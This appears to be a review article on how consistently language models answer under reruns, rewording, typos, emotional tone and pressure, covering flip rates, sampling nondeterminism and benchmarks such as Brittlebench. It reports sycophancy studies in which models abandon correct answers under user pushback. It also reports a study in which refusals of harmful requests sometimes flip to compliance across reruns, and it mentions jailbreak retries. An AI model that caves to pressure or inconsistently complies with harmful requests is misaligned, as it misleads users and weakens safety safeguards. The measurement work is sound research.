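# Output consistency of language models under perturbed, emotional and adversarial prompts

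## What output consistency means and how it is measured

Output consistency is how well a language model's answers agree when they should. A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model can answer the same question differently when a user repeats it, rewords it, surrounds it with other material, writes in distress or disputes the reply. Companies now use models to handle tasks such as refund requests, where two customers with the same case should get the same decision. Inconsistency also makes testing harder, because a typical benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) tests a model on each question once, in one wording, and the score doesn't show how the model would have answered a different wording.

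A language model's prompt is the user's question together with any instructions and earlier conversation. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling step picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer ends. Because each token depends on the ones before it, one early difference can change the rest of the answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is; at zero, the sampling step always picks the most likely token. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the whole process as p(y | x), the probability of output y given prompt x. Rerunning the same prompt samples again from the same distribution, while rewording it changes x and may change the distribution.

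Studies of consistency rely heavily on judge models and embeddings. A judge model is a language model that scores or classifies another model's output. It takes an instruction and one or two texts, and returns a label such as "correct" or "B is better". An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes for a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

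### Accuracy, consistency, robustness and appropriate variation

Consistency is agreement among a model's answers, whether or not they are correct, while accuracy is the share that are correct. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia in response to all 100 wordings of a question is perfectly consistent and always wrong. Some published measures ignore correctness by design. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gives a perfect 1.0 to a judge model that errs on every item, provided it errs identically under both phrasings. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed, so a task that always fails scores 1. Its example of low consistency is an airline's agent that approves the same refund request in three of five runs. If approval is correct, p is 0.6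 and the score is 0.04.

Models give consistent but wrong answers often enough to matter. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions, altering each question in up to ten ways and writing three variants for each type of alteration. They scored consistency from 0 to 1 by how closely the answers to the original question and its variants agreed, and sorted 23,170 observations as follows.

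| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of 0.8 or more | 84.50% | 5.24% |
| Consistency below 0.8 | 6.81% | 3.46% |

In these data, which come only from finance, consistent answers are more often correct. About 6% of the high-consistency answers are wrong, compared with about 34% of the others. But nearly nine in ten observations are high-consistency, so they account for 60% of all the errors. In 77.7% of those high-consistency errors, the model gave the identical wrong answer to every variant. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports the same pattern on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For several items, everyone who ran them got the same wrong answer, although a few of the items may have faulty answer keys.

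Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance when conditions change. Rabanser and colleagues compute it as accuracy after a change divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1, so a travel-booking program that books 80% of trips correctly from the original requests and 60% from rephrased ones scores 0.75. The model with the fixed belief about Sydney has no robustness score because its original accuracy is zero. Researchers use the term loosely. For example, the survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) includes consistency in robustness, which it defines as keeping up "performance, consistency, and reliability" across prompts.

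Appropriate variation is a change in the reply that the situation requires. If a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe for her and then adds that she has kidney disease, the advice should change. Pres and colleagues use two terms from mathematics, invariance and equivariance, to describe how outputs should respond to changes in the input. Under an invariance, a change g to the input x should leave the output f(x) unchanged, so f(g(x)) = f(x). Under an equivariance, the change should produce a matching change in the output, so f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)). Their example of a broken invariance is sycophancy, where a model shifts its answer toward the user's stated opinion even though it is irrelevant to the task. Negation, one of the ten alterations in the finance study, changes the correct answer, so giving the same answer is a mistake.

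Measures that only count changed answers do not distinguish a justified correction from a capitulation. Huang and Zhang (2026) make this point about flip rates in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, based on about 760,000 controlled replays of user pushback on eleven models. One model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without any written work. Rabanser and colleagues note that brainstorming tools are meant to produce variety, and for such tasks a high consistency score is a defect.

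### Kinds of perturbation

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a prompt, made to see whether the output changes. It is meaning-preserving if it changes neither the correct answer nor the information needed to reach it. Perturbations are classified by what they alter, and a rerun of the unchanged prompt serves as the baseline.

| What changes | Example | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
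| Nothing | Sending the same prompt five times | Stay the same |
| Surface form | Typing errors, a paraphrase, reordered options | Stay the same |
| Amount of material | An irrelevant paragraph, a long document | Stay the same unless the addition bears on the question |
| Emotional tone | Politeness, insults, expressions of distress | Keep its facts; its manner may change |
| Social pressure | "Are you sure?", or a stated opinion | Change only for a good reason |
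| Hostile intent | A jailbreak, meant to get a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse | Remain a refusal |
| The source of the input | A model rewriting its own last answer, over and over | Depends on the task |

A language model can give different answers when the same prompt is run again. The rate at which this happens is called the stochastic floor, and researchers must account for it before they attribute any effect to a perturbation. For example, in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), reordering the options of a multiple-choice question changed a closed model's answer about as often as asking again with the options in the same order.

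The classes also overlap, because a change of one kind usually involves another. For example, an emotional sentence adds words as well as emotion. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) therefore includes random text as a control alongside polite and toxic additions. The random text lowered accuracy in all seven models tested, though not significantly in one, and lowered it more than mildly toxic text did in six. Without this control, researchers could easily have attributed the effect of the added text to its tone.

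Researchers also need to check that paraphrases preserve meaning. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had one model write paraphrases and discarded any that failed either of two automatic tests of equivalence. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed that both questions meant the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset, so bad paraphrases could explain a small share of the apparent inconsistency. Studies also build their perturbations differently. *perturber* (2026), a software catalogue of 68 text perturbations in 11 families, was created because small differences in how teams simulate typing errors make their robustness figures hard to compare.

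### Flip rate, spread, rank correlation and worst-case accuracy

The flip rate is the share of test items whose scored outcome changes at least once across runs or wordings, though authors also use the name for other quantities. Faghih and colleagues call this share the non-determinism rate, and use "flip rate" only for cases where an answer that was right in the original wording is wrong in most paraphrases, or the reverse. Others count changed answers rather than changed scores, so a switch from one wrong option to another also counts. By that measure, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that, averaged over models, 15% to 30% of multiple-choice questions drew two or more different answers across six wordings.

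Testing more wordings of a question makes it more likely that the model will flip, or change its answer, at least once. In *PSF-Med* (2026), which tested medical models that read both images and text, MedGemma-4B changed its answer on 4.8% of individual question–paraphrase pairs, but 12.4% of questions flipped at least once across three paraphrases. If each paraphrase had an independent 4.8% chance of causing a flip, three would flip 13.7% of questions and ten would flip 39%. The pairwise rate stays stable as paraphrases are added, so it is easier to compare between studies. High accuracy also limits the flip rate, because a model that is nearly always right gives the same correct answer to most wordings. In the option-reordering tests of *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, the correlation between flip rate and separately measured accuracy ranged from −0.89 to −0.98.

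Spread measures how much a model's overall benchmark score varies across prompt wordings. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) computes the model's accuracy under each wording and takes the standard deviation. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses the range from best to worst score and the largest drop from the unperturbed score. It also separates variation due to wording from variation due to item difficulty.

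Rank correlation measures how similarly models rank under different wordings. For K models ranked under two wordings, Spearman's coefficient is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(K(K² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and a full reversal gives −1. With four models, swapping the top two gives Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.8. Hua and colleagues average ρ over all pairs of wordings.

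Worst-case accuracy can mean either a model's accuracy under the single worst wording or the share of items it gets right under every wording. Faghih and colleagues use the second, stricter definition and also report the share of items the model gets right under at least one wording.

A two-item benchmark can show how these measures differ. Suppose one model answers item A correctly only under wording 1 and item B correctly only under wording 2, while a second model answers A correctly and B wrongly under both wordings. Both models have 50% accuracy under each wording, but only the first model's results on individual items change with the wording.

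| Measure | Model that switches | Steady model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under wording 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy under wording 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Spread | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy under the worst wording | 50% | 50% |
| Items right under every wording | 0% | 50% |
| Items right under at least one wording | 100% | 50% |
| Flip rate | 100% | 0% |

The two models also tie under both wordings, so ranking them would not distinguish them either. Every measure built from whole-benchmark accuracy gives them the same result, because the gain on one item cancels the loss on the other.

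Something close to this happens on real benchmarks. Faghih and colleagues report that Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model, had the same accuracy on the TruthfulQA benchmark whether they scored its original answers or its majority answers across paraphrases. Yet the original and majority answers received different labels on 23.12% of the questions. Not all of these differences are gains and losses that cancel out, because the grading has a third label, "not attempted", and a change between a wrong answer and no answer doesn't affect accuracy. Hua and colleagues provide a clearer example. Gemma-2's scores on the science questions of ARC-Challenge had a spread of only 0.005 across twelve wordings. But when human annotators checked 50 of those questions, the model was either right under all twelve wordings or wrong under all twelve for only 86% of them. On GPQA Diamond, a harder set, the figure was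 52%. Hua and colleagues conclude that much reported sensitivity to wording comes from faulty scoring. Their evidence supports this conclusion for average scores and rankings, but much less for individual answers.

### Comparing answers in free text

All of these measures need a rule for when two answers count as the same. For multiple-choice questions, the simple rule is to compare the chosen letters, but this can mislead because a model biased towards one position will keep choosing "C" even when the answer listed there changes. Free-text answers are harder to compare because wording is an unreliable guide to meaning. "Yes, from 1912" and "It did, starting in 1912" agree completely but share almost no words. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" contradict each other but differ by only one word.

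Exact matching compares strings of characters, sometimes after light clean-up, so it counts a correct answer in unexpected words as a failure. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) used a looser, fuzzy match, which had the same problem. Of 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently on a hard question, the match marked 52 wrong, but about 30% of those 52 were correct answers in a different form. Matching works well where answers have a standard form. On the MATH benchmark, Hua and colleagues simplified the algebra before comparing answers, and the average rank correlation across wordings was 0.96, the same as with a judge model.

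Log-likelihood scoring, common for multiple-choice tests, takes the option the model assigns the highest probability, instead of reading its written answer. This method can greatly exaggerate the effect of wording. With it, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the twelve wordings. The spread was 0.28, compared with 0.005 when the judge model scored the answers.

Embedding distance tolerates rewording but changes little when a small edit reverses the meaning. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. One embedding model scored the paraphrase at 0.82 and the negation at 0.94. Of the nine models compared, eight placed the negation closer to the original and one scored the two equally. This is only one sentence, however, and over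 a larger set of near-paraphrases the embeddings placed the paraphrase closer in 77% of cases. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found the same weakness in working software. When an instruction to withhold a study drug was changed to "administer", its similarity to the original was still 0.9608, and a filter meant to catch altered instructions missed all 56 harmful changes he tried. But when reversals and paraphrases shared equally many words with the original, the two best embedding models told them apart fairly well (0.79 to 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing). His test sets are small, with ten pairs per condition, but they suggest that embeddings hold some information about reversals that a fixed similarity threshold does not use.

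Judge models assess meaning and handle both problems better, but they are also inconsistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) lists the sources of this inconsistency: chance variation between runs, a preference for whichever answer comes first, sensitivity to temperature and to the wording of the instruction, and disagreement between judges. Across sixteen judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), agreement between repeated verdicts averaged 0.943 on one benchmark and 0.911 on a harder one. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges two wordings of the same question, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and subtracted each judge's disagreement with itself when the wording stayed the same. Rewording still reduced agreement on all four of their tasks, most of all when the judge had to give a rating from one to five. A tested model whose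 answers never changed would therefore still appear inconsistent on some items because the judge's verdicts changed.

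## Why the same prompt can produce different answers

An unchanged prompt can produce different answers for two reasons. Software usually chooses each token partly at random, and the arithmetic behind the token probabilities can vary slightly between runs. Setting the temperature to zero removes the first source of variation but not the second.

### Temperature and sampling

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, known as a logit. The software divides each logit z by the temperature T and converts the results into probabilities with the softmax function:

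pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose there are only three possible tokens, A, B and C, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities at three temperatures are as follows.

| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The lower the temperature, the more likely the software is to choose the most probable token. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. At other temperatures, the random choice depends on a starting number called the seed. Two runs with the same seed choose the same tokens as long as the probabilities are also the same.

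A single early token can shape the whole answer. If a reply to "Should I take this job?" happens to start with "Yes", the model will probably go on to give reasons for taking it. Longer answers also have more chances to diverge. If the sampler picks the most likely token 99% of the time, even a short answer of 100 tokens has only a 37% chance of using the most likely token at every step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) records the position of the first token that differs between two runs to show how early they diverge.

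### Why temperature zero is not fully repeatable

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The order of addition therefore affects the result. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 rounds back to 1230, and adding another 4 still gives 1230. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1230 + 8, which rounds to 1240.

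These errors are tiny, but they can change the answer when two tokens are nearly tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show a case where "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. They tested four small models at temperature zero on twelve set-ups, varying the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs) and the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. In a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's text diverged at some point on over 90% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, compared with 2.2% in a 32-bit format. Accuracy was steadier than the text, with a standard deviation across set-ups of about 1 percentage point on MATH500 in the 16-bit format, though it was 9 points on AIME'24, which has only 30 problems.

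Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to parallel threads on the GPU, a common explanation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, quotes this explanation and disputes it. Horace He and his colleagues repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results. But the result for one row of numbers changed when they computed it in a batch of 2,048 instead of alone. Servers combine requests from many users, and the software divides up the additions differently depending on the batch size. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The results from Yuan and colleagues also fit the batch-size explanation, since they changed the batch size and hardware between runs.

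He's team then asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight gave it as "New York City", which is also correct.

They rewrote the three operations that add up long lists of numbers, so that the order of addition stays the same at any batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The change made generation slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an alternative, LLM-42, which generates text in the usual way, then verifies it and redoes any part that fails. Its overhead is roughly proportional to the share of traffic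 that needs repeatable output.

Fixing the seed does not solve this problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random choice of tokens, while repeatable arithmetic requires changes to the server. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that rounding may also affect answers above temperature zero, because it shifts the probabilities from which the software samples. Yuan and colleagues found that average scores from sampled runs usually varied more across set-ups with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit numbers, though not in every test on AIME'24.

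### The stochastic floor

For a question with a right and a wrong outcome, the stochastic floor is the probability that two runs disagree. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p, and each run is independent. Two runs disagree if the first is right and the second wrong, or the reverse. Each case has probability p(1 − p), so the total is 2p(1 − p), which is 9.5% for p = 0.95 and 50% for p = 0.5. The consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues use, (2p − 1)², equals 1 minus twice this probability, so a model with p = 0.95 scores 0.81.

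If researchers run each question once in its original wording and once as a paraphrase, and 12% of the answers differ, run-to-run variation would account for most of the difference if 9.5% of answers also differ between two runs of the same wording. This baseline rises with the number of runs. If a model gives one of two answers with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, the chance that k runs do not all agree is 1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.95, that is 22.6% with five runs and 64.2% with twenty. A flip rate across five wordings should therefore be compared with the rate of disagreement across five runs of the same wording.

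Average accuracy alone does not determine the floor. A model with a 95% chance of answering each question correctly has a floor of 9.5%, while one that always gets the same 95% of questions right has a floor of zero.

### Refusals that change between runs

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested whether models refuse harmful requests consistently. It used 876 requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, producing 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

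Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of a request's 20 responses that receive the most common label. If a model refuses 10 times, partly complies 7 times and fully complies 3 times, the index is 0.5. He calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8. A flip requires only one response with a different label, so flips are more common than unstable requests.

| Model | Mean index, all 20 runs | Flip rate at 0 | At 0.3 | At 0.7 | At 1.0 | Flip rate, all 20 runs |
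|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The average flip rate rose from 7.8% at temperature zero to 19.4% at 1.0, although Qwen 3's rate levelled off after 0.3. Full compliance, however, was lowest at 1.0 (3.0%). Larsen suggests that responses at that temperature may be less coherent. Many flips involved only partial compliance. When he counted partial compliance as refusal, the average flip rate across all 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

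Larsen also estimated how often a single run gives the same label as the majority of all 20. For Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in this analysis, the figure was 92.5%. The majority of three runs matched 95.1% of the time, and the majority of ten matched 97.8%. When the temperature was fixed, one run matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at 1.0. He recommends one run at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when a test combines temperatures. The evidence for using five runs at high temperatures is weak because he compared them only with the majority of the same five runs, which they match by construction.

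The judge causes some of the flips. Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses of two of the models. The judges agreed on 89.1% of labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate was 27.3% when Claude was the judge and 32% when Llama 3.1 70B was. When Larsen kept only the responses that both judges labeled the same way, the flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%.

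He also checked cases where a model gave exactly the same text five times at temperature zero. Qwen 2.5 did this for 154 requests, and Claude, the judge, still gave mixed labels for nine of them. The judge alone therefore caused at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero. If the same rate applied to all 876 requests, the judge would cause about 51 flips. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge gave mixed labels in only one of 643 such cases.

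The unstable requests were concentrated in one category, copyright. Larsen sorted requests by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. The overall flip rates therefore probably overstate how often these models change their answers to more dangerous requests. The study does not cover larger models or jailbreaks, where an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works.

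### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Agents are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks, such as issuing a refund or changing a booking. Researchers often run each task k times and report three figures: average success, the share of tasks with at least one success (pass@k), and the share where every run succeeds (pass^k). In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each at temperature 1.0. They judged success mainly by whether the agent left the company's database in the correct state. The table gives results for six of the models they tested, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The last three columns come from their counts of tasks that always or never succeeded.

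| Model | Average success | Succeeded in all 20 runs | Succeeded at least once | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 16.2% | 86.8% | 70.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 71.0% | 25.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 93.9% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 7.5% | 89.3% | 81.9% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but Opus succeeded every time on nearly twice as many tasks. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest flip rate of the six, partly because it failed 147 tasks in all 20 runs. Kimi K3 completed almost every task at least once, but few of them every time. A company that can check the results and retry might prefer Kimi K3, while one whose agent issues refunds unsupervised would be better off with Opus.

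Raising the average success rate to the power of 20 underestimates the chance that all 20 runs succeed. For Opus, whose average is 66.5%, this gives about 0.03%, while the actual figure is 47.5%, because some tasks are much easier than others. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows more generally that hidden differences between trials raise the chance that all succeed and lower the chance that at least one does.

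These flip rates reflect more than the model's own randomness, because another language model played the customer and its wording also varied between runs. Twenty successful runs also don't prove that an agent will always complete a task, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out. An agent with a 95% chance of success would pass all 20 runs 36% of the time.

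Agents are inconsistent at lower temperatures too. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero except for reasoning models, which kept their default settings. Outcomes stayed inconsistent even as accuracy improved over two years of releases, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions in each run but in a different order. The study's newest models were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it did not include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, the two steadiest models in the table above.

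Consistency also depends on the type of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at analytical tasks that required a decision to proceed, divert or stop. On each "stop" task, GPT-6 Astra either succeeded in all three attempts or failed in all three. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on those tasks and steadier on the "go" tasks, though even there it succeeded at least once on 54.2% and every time on only 31.2%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* criticizes many papers for reporting only average success, often from a single run, which would hide such differences.

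## Rewording, reformatting and typing errors

A user can reword a question, lay it out differently or mistype a few words without changing the correct answer. Researchers agree that such changes sometimes alter a model's reply but disagree about how often and why. *Brittlebench* reports that recent models lose several percentage points of accuracy, while Hua and colleagues attribute most of the reported sensitivity to software that marks correct answers wrong.

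### Early findings

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, published by Melanie Sclar and colleagues in 2023, tested changes in casing, spacing and the separators between parts of a prompt. Faghih and colleagues cite its finding that formatting alone could change accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. *State of What Art?*, a large 2024 study by Moran Mizrahi and colleagues, found significant differences in accuracy between versions of the same prompt and called for testing on many prompts. In the same year, Anton Voronov and colleagues found that no format worked best for every model, so testers could not solve the problem by agreeing on one format.

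*ProSA*, by Jingming Zhuo and colleagues (2024), looked at individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. Its PromptSensiScore measures how much a model's responses to one question vary across equivalent prompts. According to Alkaeed's summary in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), responses varied less in larger models, when the prompt included solved examples (few-shot prompting), and when the model gave its output a higher probability. All these studies used models that are now several generations old, so they show that the effect exists but are a poor guide to its present size.

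### Why surface form can change an answer

Typing errors can change a model's answer by altering tokenisation, the splitting of text into tokens. A common word is often a single token, but a misspelling usually breaks it into several fragments that rarely appear together in the training data. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in which typing errors lengthened a problem from 48 tokens to 63. The errors also affected attention, the calculation that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. The damaged fragments received 67% of the attention, and the model's answer changed from the correct 14 to 4, a number copied from the question.

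Models also tend to continue the patterns in their prompts. When *Brittlebench* split words in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the models copied the splits into their code and wrote lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". The logic was right but the code could not run, and the score of Qwen3-32B, an open model, fell from 37.2% to 0.9%. However, developers train models on instructions in many formats, which should make them less dependent on any one. Hua and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt that modern models are as sensitive as earlier studies suggested.

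In one comparison that Hua and colleagues describe, changing the labels on multiple-choice options from letters such as "A:" to numbers such as "(1)" completely reversed the ranking of four open models on the science questions of ARC-Challenge.

Lastly, a new layout can cause scoring errors. If it leads the model to write "I would go with the second one" where the scoring program accepts only a letter, the program marks a correct answer wrong.

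### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench*, which researchers at Meta led and revised in October 2026, applies 15 alterations to existing benchmarks. They fall into four groups.

| Group | Alterations |
|---|---|
| Word level | Typing errors, missing function words such as "of", spaces around punctuation, runs of spaces, merged words, split words |
| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the start and end |
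| Added context | A persona, an emotional phrase, an explanatory rewording |
| Paraphrase | New vocabulary, new sentence structure, a free rewording |

Some of these alterations are severe. The default setting gives every word a 50% chance of a typing error, far higher than most users' error rate. The researchers still found that nearly all the altered questions could be answered. They had GPT-5 check 2,400 examples of the four riskiest alterations, and it found only five that had lost essential information, for example because a split had damaged the phrase "greater than". Three human experts checked a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's in 94% of cases.

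The main test covers six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost on average across the six, with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Word level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
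| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 4.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 | 5.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

Damaging individual words lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points, regardless of model size. Padding lowered the open models' scores much more than those of the two commercial models. Paraphrasing had little negative effect except on GPT-5, and all three kinds of paraphrase raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers suggest it may have made the questions easier by using more standard language.

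Each figure in the first four columns is the worst result in its group, so the averages describe a model's worst cases rather than its typical ones. Averaged over all 15 alterations, Claude Opus 4.5 loses 1.5 points, GPT-5 loses 4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B loses 4.7. Llama is barely more sensitive than GPT-5 on this measure. Its worst-case average of 11.45 comes mostly from two alterations, the quotation marks and the persona.

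GPT-5's results are also oddly uniform. Ten of the 15 alterations lowered its score by between 3.6 and 5.7 points, although they range from extra spaces around punctuation to a complete paraphrase. The similar losses may have a common cause in the test set-up. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's loss from paraphrasing runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points, because it reflects differences between only six benchmarks.

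A single alteration also changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Even one swap between neighbouring models counts as a change, though it leaves the rank correlation at 0.94. The average correlation with the original ranking was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.63 for line breaks and 0.67 for quotation marks.

Combining two alterations usually worsened performance further. In a test of Qwen3 8B on MMLU, some pairs reduced accuracy by up to 45 points, and the order of the alterations affected the result.

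Step-by-step reasoning helped only a little. When Claude Opus 4.5 was asked to reason before answering, its loss on three of the most harmful word-level alterations fell from 2.79 points to 2.38, a reduction of about 15%. A judge model also rated the reasoning lower when the question contained errors. The losses with and without reasoning are both smaller than the 4.3 to 6.5 points Claude lost on the same alterations in the main test. This may be because the reasoning analysis left out every question where the software could not extract an answer, or because it seems to weight questions equally, so large benchmarks count for more. The results do not separate these explanations, but if the first is right, part of the main loss came from scoring.

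Other results in the same data also suggest scoring problems. With solved examples in the prompt and quotation marks around the question, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.67%, well below chance. The software read only the option written between a pair of answer tags, so the quotation marks probably led the model to omit or damage the tags. On GSM8K, *Brittlebench* reports a score of 53.8% for Llama 3.3 70B before any alteration, while Zhu and colleagues measured 95% for the same model on a sample of 100 problems. The *Brittlebench* set-up therefore misses many correct answers the model can give, either because the software fails to find them or because the prompt does not lead the model to work through the problem. The score rose to 65.6% when the researchers added context, so it is hard to treat the original prompt as a neutral baseline.

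### Separating wording from difficulty

A model's results vary for two reasons: some questions are harder than others, and some wordings of a question produce a correct answer while others do not. *Brittlebench* separates these with the law of total variance. Let pᵢ be the share of wordings under which the model answers item i correctly, and let p be the average of all the pᵢ. Each result is either 1 (correct) or 0 (wrong), so the variance of all the results is p(1 − p), and the variance among the wordings of item i is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The split is then:

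p(1 − p) = average of (pᵢ − p)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term on the right measures how much items differ in difficulty, and the second measures how much results change within an item. The equation holds because the first term equals the average of pᵢ² minus p² and the second equals p minus the average of pᵢ², so they sum to p − p².

Suppose a model answers four items under four wordings, with the following results.

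| Item | Results | pᵢ | Within-item variance, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) | Difference in difficulty, (pᵢ − p)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1111 | 1 | 0 | 0.191 |
| B | 1110 | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.035 |
| C | 1100 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.004 |
| D | 0000 | 0 | 0 | 0.316 |
| Average | | 0.5625 | 0.109 | 0.137 |

The total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375 = 0.246, which is the sum of 0.109 and 0.137. The wording share is 0.109 divided by 0.246, or 44%. *Brittlebench* calls this share the brittleness score. It was around one half for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. When the researchers grouped the data by benchmark instead, the score was above one half for MMLU and GPQA, while differences in difficulty accounted for most of the variance in the other four.

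One of the score's three weaknesses is that the researchers ran each wording only once, so chance variation between runs counts as an effect of wording. If a model answered each question correctly 95% of the time, whatever the wording, its errors would fall at random across questions and wordings. With many wordings, nearly all the variance would be within items, and the brittleness score would approach 100% even though wording had no effect. The researchers acknowledge this and describe their figure as an upper limit. They ran Claude at temperature zero, which reduces chance variation but doesn't eliminate it.

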